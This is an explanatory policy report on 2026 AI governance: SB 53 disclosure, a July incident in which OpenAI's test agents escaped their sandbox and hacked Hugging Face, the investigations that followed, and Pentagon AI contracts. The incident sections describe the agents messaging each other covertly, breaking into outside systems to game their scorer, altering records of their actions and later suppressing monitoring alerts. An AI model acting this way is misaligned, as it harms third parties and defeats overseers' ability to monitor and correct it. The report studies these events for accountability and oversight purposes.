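In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. OpenAI describes it as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". It sets out risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says it will assign each new model a tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines which safeguards the company must apply.

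OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune found no tiers in the system cards for any of these releases. The Midas Project counts them as three violations of SB 53. It considers the missing loss-of-control assessment especially serious because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

OpenAI had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. Readers therefore learned a good deal about Astra's hacking abilities even without a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the card contains nothing to replace the missing tier for that danger.

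OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can use one framework for its main decisions and still owe the public the assessments it promised in another, particularly one it wrote to meet legal requirements.

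Whether OpenAI broke a rule depends partly on what it promised to publish. The Midas Project says OpenAI committed to publishing the assessments. If OpenAI promised only to make them, it could have complied with its framework by assigning the tiers internally. It may also have included them in its confidential reports to the EU's AI Office.

An internal assessment still might not satisfy SB 53, because the law requires a public summary of catastrophic risks, including loss of control. OpenAI might have dealt with that risk elsewhere in the card without using the tiers. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it reported Apollo's tests of sabotage and deception. But a reader would then have to work out which tier the results implied and which safeguards OpenAI had promised for that tier.

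California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over the July attack, could ask for the dated assessments. If OpenAI assigned the tiers before each release, it could publish them without helping attackers, because each tier is just a number from one to three.

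## When developers disclosed the 2026 hacking incidents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its models attacked another company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the test.

An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using software tools. In May, a team at OpenAI saw agents get onto the internet without permission, but the public didn't learn of this until August.

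### Who knew what, and when

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with dates that Dubach, a blogger, took from Hugging Face's own account.

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave each other messages through an unapproved channel | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents that are taking a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call responders |
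| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
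| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | The public |

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model was involved. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It did so "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

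While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack five days after the agents entered its production systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after they entered, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. The detailed reports came out 36 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Some of this last delay is easy to defend, because the agents had used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing a full account before those companies fixed them would have helped criminals.

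OpenAI's first announcement did not make clear which model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable "pre-release" model. In August OpenAI said the unnamed model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and that had done most of the hacking. The outside investigators put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at about 5%. "Pre-release" suggested a model that customers would eventually receive, along with a system card, whereas nobody outside OpenAI would normally have heard of a research prototype.

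### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The first was in late May, 46 days before the break-in, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The second was the alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents had built a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

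The third chance came after the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, tightened access and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The dates support Axios, because by 5 July OpenAI had all the information it needed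 to keep the tests switched off, but the people making the decision had only part of it.

Hugging Face might also have benefited from an earlier warning. In May, other OpenAI agents had set up pages on the site using Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI's staff had spotted and reported the activity at the time, Hugging Face would have known six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's agents could get onto its site.

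### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. According to Redwood Research (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI. In a post introducing their findings, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers took no payment from the company.

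The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had said the models broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to their test. But the most common reason for joining the attack, according to the agents' reasoning, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's first explanation.

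The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine several other questions:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had got into the companies' systems;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack, and whether its fixes would prevent another.

They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI confirm key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

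OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report (METR, 2026). The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is useful because readers would at least know if something important was missing.

LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* were divided. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI controlled the scope and could refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days and then invited the team back twice. Readers also noticed that the investigators had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. In one case the investigators had to correct an AI analyst that failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

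The report provides good evidence about how the agents behaved but little about how OpenAI behaved, which was outside its scope. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained "an open question". OpenAI has partly answered that question in its own report, but nobody independent has checked the answer.

METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It would like independent researchers to carry out or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

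### Incidents at other companies

Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it detected the attack itself and announced it. Most of the other known incidents became public only because a developer or journalist revealed them, and their accounts usually included fewer dates.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Delay from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
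| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: a German website | May | | | 4 September, by Reuters | 96 to 126 days |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June | | | By 16 November | |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | Up to 120 days |
| Meta: outside organisations | | | | By 9 September | |
| Google | | | | | |

According to Mission Local, the German case became public when Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a website. The Australian case is an allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the state claims that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on the sites (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models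 broke into real companies during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly.

The blank cells in the notice column matter most. A company that doesn't know an agent has been in its systems can't change its passwords or check what the agent copied. OpenAI has said it notified the organisations affected by its agents, but without dates, outsiders can't tell whether it did so within a day or after several months.

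Google's row is empty, but that doesn't show that its models have behaved better. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a model escaping its test environment, and warned against assuming that it hadn't happened elsewhere. Within weeks, Meta disclosed incidents of its own. The Decoder also reports that METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though these were not necessarily break-ins.

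### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are at risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), lists three kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury;
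- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no sign that they injured anyone. The attack also fell far short of the law's standard for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

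The California Legislature included a fourth kind of incident that doesn't require an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive the company, so KQED oversimplifies when it writes that SB 53 "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could better argue that the agents often tried to fool an automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The state would also have to show that the agents' conduct materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is harder than showing that they broke into a company.

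Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence that agents had tried to tamper with records. The office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

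The 15-day deadline would have made little difference by itself, because the definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed it publicly. If discovery means when staff first saw agents on the internet without permission, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack.

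In November, California's officials proposed changing both. Under their plan, a developer would report any loss of control within 48 hours, even if nobody was hurt. If this rule had applied on 5 July, and OpenAI had recognised what it found that day as a loss of control, the state would have heard by 7 July, the day the tests restarted. A report might not have stopped the attack, but an official could have asked why OpenAI thought it was safe to continue.

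Europe's rules are broader. Under the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it causes an injury. If the Code covered this attack, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether the company filed one.

### California's lawsuit

Other officials asked OpenAI for information after the attack. Fifteen states were demanding transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress asked for key records, but Mission Local reports that they had little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*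 dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

Bonta sued on 16 November. SB 53 did not require a report, so he relied on two older, much more general laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against public nuisances, which harm a community or a considerable number of people. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its main company and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

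The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate protection, though no court has yet tested its allegations. The state says the company deliberately removed safeguards during training and testing, used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It therefore considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

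The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office also says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. The state says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

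OpenAI's report supports some of the complaint. The company acknowledges that it had switched safeguards off and that its staff had seen earlier warnings, and its timeline shows that agents were back on the internet a day after the tests restarted. But it had a good reason to switch the safeguards off, since testing a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. The state's stronger argument is that a company testing a model without safeguards needs a much more secure environment.

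The state's complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its report, OpenAI says its own monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. The difference could matter in court because the state uses its version as evidence of poor monitoring. Even in OpenAI's version, the alarm came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

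Besides court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, the state wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition. Each defendant would pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger number by counting every misleading statement, or every person who relied on one. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

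OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. His complaint that the state is singling OpenAI out has some merit. The state built part of its case on incidents that OpenAI reported, and a competitor that did not report similar incidents would be harder to sue. Unless the law requires every developer to report, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to disclose less.

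A 31-page complaint opened the case, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). When IBTimes UK reported on the complaint, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a public nuisance.

### Disclosing internal deployments

A lawsuit can only bring out information after something has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on the models they use internally, and divide what they should disclose into four categories:

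- **Capabilities:** how an internal model compares with the company's public ones, how it scores on relevant tests and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models.
- **Usage:** which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts the model, and how it has tested those measures.
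- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, which kinds of behaviour it watches for and how it will respond to them.

In one sample disclosure, which they consider a priority, a developer states which worrying behaviours it monitors and what it plans to do when it sees one. OpenAI could have said before June whether secret messages between agents counted as worrying, and who had the power to stop a test. Outsiders could then have judged whether the on-call staff followed the plan when they let the run continue on 27 June. Without that disclosure, critics can only say the decision looks wrong in hindsight.

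The main security risk of such disclosures is that an attacker or a model could use details of a company's monitors to evade them. The July attack shows that this risk is realistic. Some agents had read a published paper about their test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had found the answer. Much of what they did afterwards was an attempt to get around that check. This is a good reason to give such details only to regulators and trusted experts, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

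They also say that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. They suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. This would make companies more willing to cooperate, but the public would have to trust that somebody acted on the findings.

The proposal might have missed the model behind most of the July attack. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does important work for the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems. A model that is only taking a test does none of these things. Their definition fits a later case better. According to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A reporting rule should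 also cover models in testing, since developers often remove safeguards at that stage.

Timing is another difficulty. Charnock and colleagues consider two formats, a section in the system card or a separate periodic report. They prefer the periodic report, which suits this case because a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release would have had no system card. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. Under the 90-day limit alone, OpenAI could have waited until 24 August to report what its team saw on 26 May.

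They discuss a better trigger, taken from other researchers, that would require a developer to update its report whenever something invalidates its published argument that a model is safe. If OpenAI's argument had depended on agents having no internet access, the first agent to get online in May would have triggered an update.

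## The terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts

Risk assessments under SB 53 leave out lawful military use, so the public learns about the terms of that use mainly from press releases, company statements and lawsuits. Since July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made agreements with most of the leading American developers, but most of the text of these agreements is still secret.

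### The 2025 prototype contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows" for the military. The department could spend up to $200 million on each contract, but did not guarantee that amount. The announcement mentioned warfighting, intelligence and office systems, but no limits on what the military could do with the models.

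CDAO also didn't name the type of contract, saying only that it had used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning its own power to buy. But when the department gave notice of OpenAI's award in June, it described the deal as a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Congress created such agreements partly to attract companies that don't normally work for the military. They are free of most of the rules for ordinary federal purchases, so the two sides can negotiate many of the terms from scratch. An outsider who has read one agreement therefore can't assume that the next is similar.

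American agencies announce large contracts but don't usually publish them. Anyone who wants the text has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government can withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information. The news site The Intercept had to sue to get the AI contracts.

### What The Intercept obtained

The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026). The documents cover the four 2025 contracts and later amendments, but include only one agreement for a classified network, OpenAI's. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also filed a brief supporting California against xAI, helped with the case.

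All four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the developer to exchange information. The Pentagon can give a developer datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The developer comments on those plans and briefs officials on how its best models perform and where it expects the technology to go. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

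The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers of their own future models, so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise". The Pentagon may therefore hear about a risk before regulators do, and the public may never hear about it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have little evidence behind them and favour risks that suit the companies. She considers it a conflict of interest for them to judge their own products. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, who know the most about their unreleased models, but it would be safer to have someone else check their forecasts. The Intercept does not report any such check.

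Later versions of the contracts added to what the Pentagon was buying. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, so readers can't tell who carries out the oversight or whether the section gives OpenAI any rights.

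None of the released Google or xAI papers contains such a section. The government hadn't yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the absence doesn't show how their models are overseen there.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to detail how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. She thinks this closeness casts doubt on the limits that companies say they have placed on military use. The papers are good evidence that the two sides work closely, but a company could do so and still hold the military to strict limits, so a reader needs the clauses that set those limits to judge them.

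### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to get onto the Pentagon's classified networks, which it did through Palantir, a company that sells data software to the military. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

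The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that the department objected to a clause in Anthropic's terms barring customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

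The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor shouldn't dictate how. A January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by longform.social, directed the department to seek "any lawful use" wording in its contracts and to buy models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The military buys most equipment on these terms. A truck manufacturer, for example, doesn't approve the missions its trucks go on, and an army can't easily plan an operation if a supplier might object to it.

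Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe, whether or not they were legal. The disagreement matters because "lawful" is a weak limit. American agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data about Americans from commercial brokers, and a model could sort through far more of it than human staff could. No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, and the main rules on them are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore lets the Pentagon set some of the limits itself.

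Outsiders still can't establish exactly what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those categories are far broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have had an earlier version of the terms in mind, or the two sides may read the same clause differently. Seeing the final offers would settle the question.

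### OpenAI's red lines

Talks with Anthropic collapsed on 27 February 2026. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to provide its models for classified networks, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called "definitely rushed". On 28 February, the company published three "red lines" and part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It added further wording on surveillance on 2 March.

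| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording it published | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with data the government has bought | Information about Americans that the system picks up unintentionally |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Cases where no rule requires human control |
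| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

The contract begins by permitting use of the system for "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. Its limits on weapons and automated decisions depend on rules outside the contract, so the published wording requires human involvement only where those rules do.

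OpenAI says the contract's limits would hold even if the government changed the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published passage supports this only in part. It cites one Pentagon directive, dated January 2023, for the testing of autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, its lawyers could argue that the limit on the use of OpenAI's systems had relaxed too. Another clause may prevent this, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

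The company relies on technical limits as well as legal ones. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is good in the case of a drone that has to work without a radio link, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected and receives its targets from a model in a data centre.

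The first version of the surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could be read as permitting monitoring with a few constraints. After widespread criticism, the department agreed to the stronger wording in the table. The ban on using bought data is a gain because buying data was the most obvious legal route to mass surveillance. But the new text covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, and the published passages don't define either word.

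OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) won't use its services without a new agreement. The contract wording OpenAI quotes doesn't include this promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote in March that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised more questions than it answered. The amendment released in the lawsuit can't show whether the contract includes the promise, because it is dated three days before OpenAI announced the additions.

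In OpenAI's view, its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Outsiders can't compare the two without the full texts. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a critical essay, reports that some observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic similar ones. The published wording partly supports this suspicion. The Pentagon promised little on weapons and automated decisions beyond following rules that already bound it, but it conceded more on surveillance.

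### The pages on "minimal refusal rates"

Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse a request. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in an updated contract labelled P00003. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

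OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft. He said OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says the pages were drafts, which it gave The Intercept by mistake.

Some of the evidence counts against that explanation. The Intercept asked only for final contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about this document, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires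 crossing" between the released documents and the real contract.

None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the clause. The document signed in February shows that the company agreed to something called P00003, but a draft and a final version could share that label. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the lawyer may have confirmed it without checking. In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the clause. Releasing the same page of the signed contract, with only the secret parts removed, would show whether OpenAI agreed to it.

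The request can have a legitimate purpose. A commercial model might refuse to summarise a report on explosives, even for a bomb disposal unit that needs the summary. But the same change could make a model less likely to refuse an illegal or reckless order. OpenAI wrote in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. The public doesn't know how often the military version refuses requests, or which ones it refuses.

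### Google's clause and the bans that companies dropped

Google's agreement for classified networks reportedly allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". On its own, the phrase sets no limit except the law. Other clauses may narrow it, as they do in OpenAI's contract, but The Intercept was still waiting for this agreement and others in September. Google, xAI and Anthropic didn't answer its questions about their contracts. Readers have only this phrase from Google's agreement, whereas they can check OpenAI's account of its contract against some of the wording.

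Both companies used to have stricter public rules. OpenAI's terms of use banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024. Until 2025, Google had a pledge not to apply AI to surveillance or to technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google would have had to refuse some legal uses under that pledge, but with a lawful-purpose clause it could refuse them only if another term in the contract allowed it.

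These bans were company policies, which the companies could change whenever they liked. A limit in a signed contract is harder to change because the customer has to agree, but few people can read the contracts, whereas the old policies were public.

### Seven companies or eight

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for its classified networks. Reports differ on whether seven or eight companies signed. Eight is the better figure, because DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* names them all: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. xAI is not listed separately because SpaceX had bought it earlier in the year.

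Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, distinct from the developers of closed and open models, so the announcement doesn't necessarily give the Pentagon eight rival frontier models.

The agreements cover secure networks at Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive information. The companies will provide their technology "for lawful operational use", according to the press release. That wording leaves open whether any contract contains further limits. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies already had permission to operate on the networks, and Pentagon spokespeople didn't reply to its questions.

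Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the department had learned this from a partner, plainly Anthropic, that didn't want to work with it the way the department wanted.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. The government has normally reserved this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without taking these steps. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

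In early March the department formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts because, as Lawfare explains, claims under one of the laws must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The two cases had different results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
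| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: temporary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no suspension of the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Strikes down this designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

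### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

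The memo assumed that Anthropic could still access its models through a back door after delivering them. The government later abandoned this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust".

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. It had imposed what amounted to a permanent ban without notice or a hearing. It had also exceeded the powers the law gave Hegseth. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

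Without a hearing, Anthropic had no chance to correct the department's risk assessment, which Lin found was "based on a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", as quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She thought the company could easily have cleared this up if asked. The mistake came to light only because a lawsuit forced the government to produce the memo.

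The ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. The ruling also covered eight other agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Anthropic met the other law's definition of a risk, which covers the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this required malice. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". He held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

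On that reading, the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The court thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use this control to stop Claude from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California court.

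According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the claim about a back door had been abandoned. The court also cited occasions when Claude reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems.

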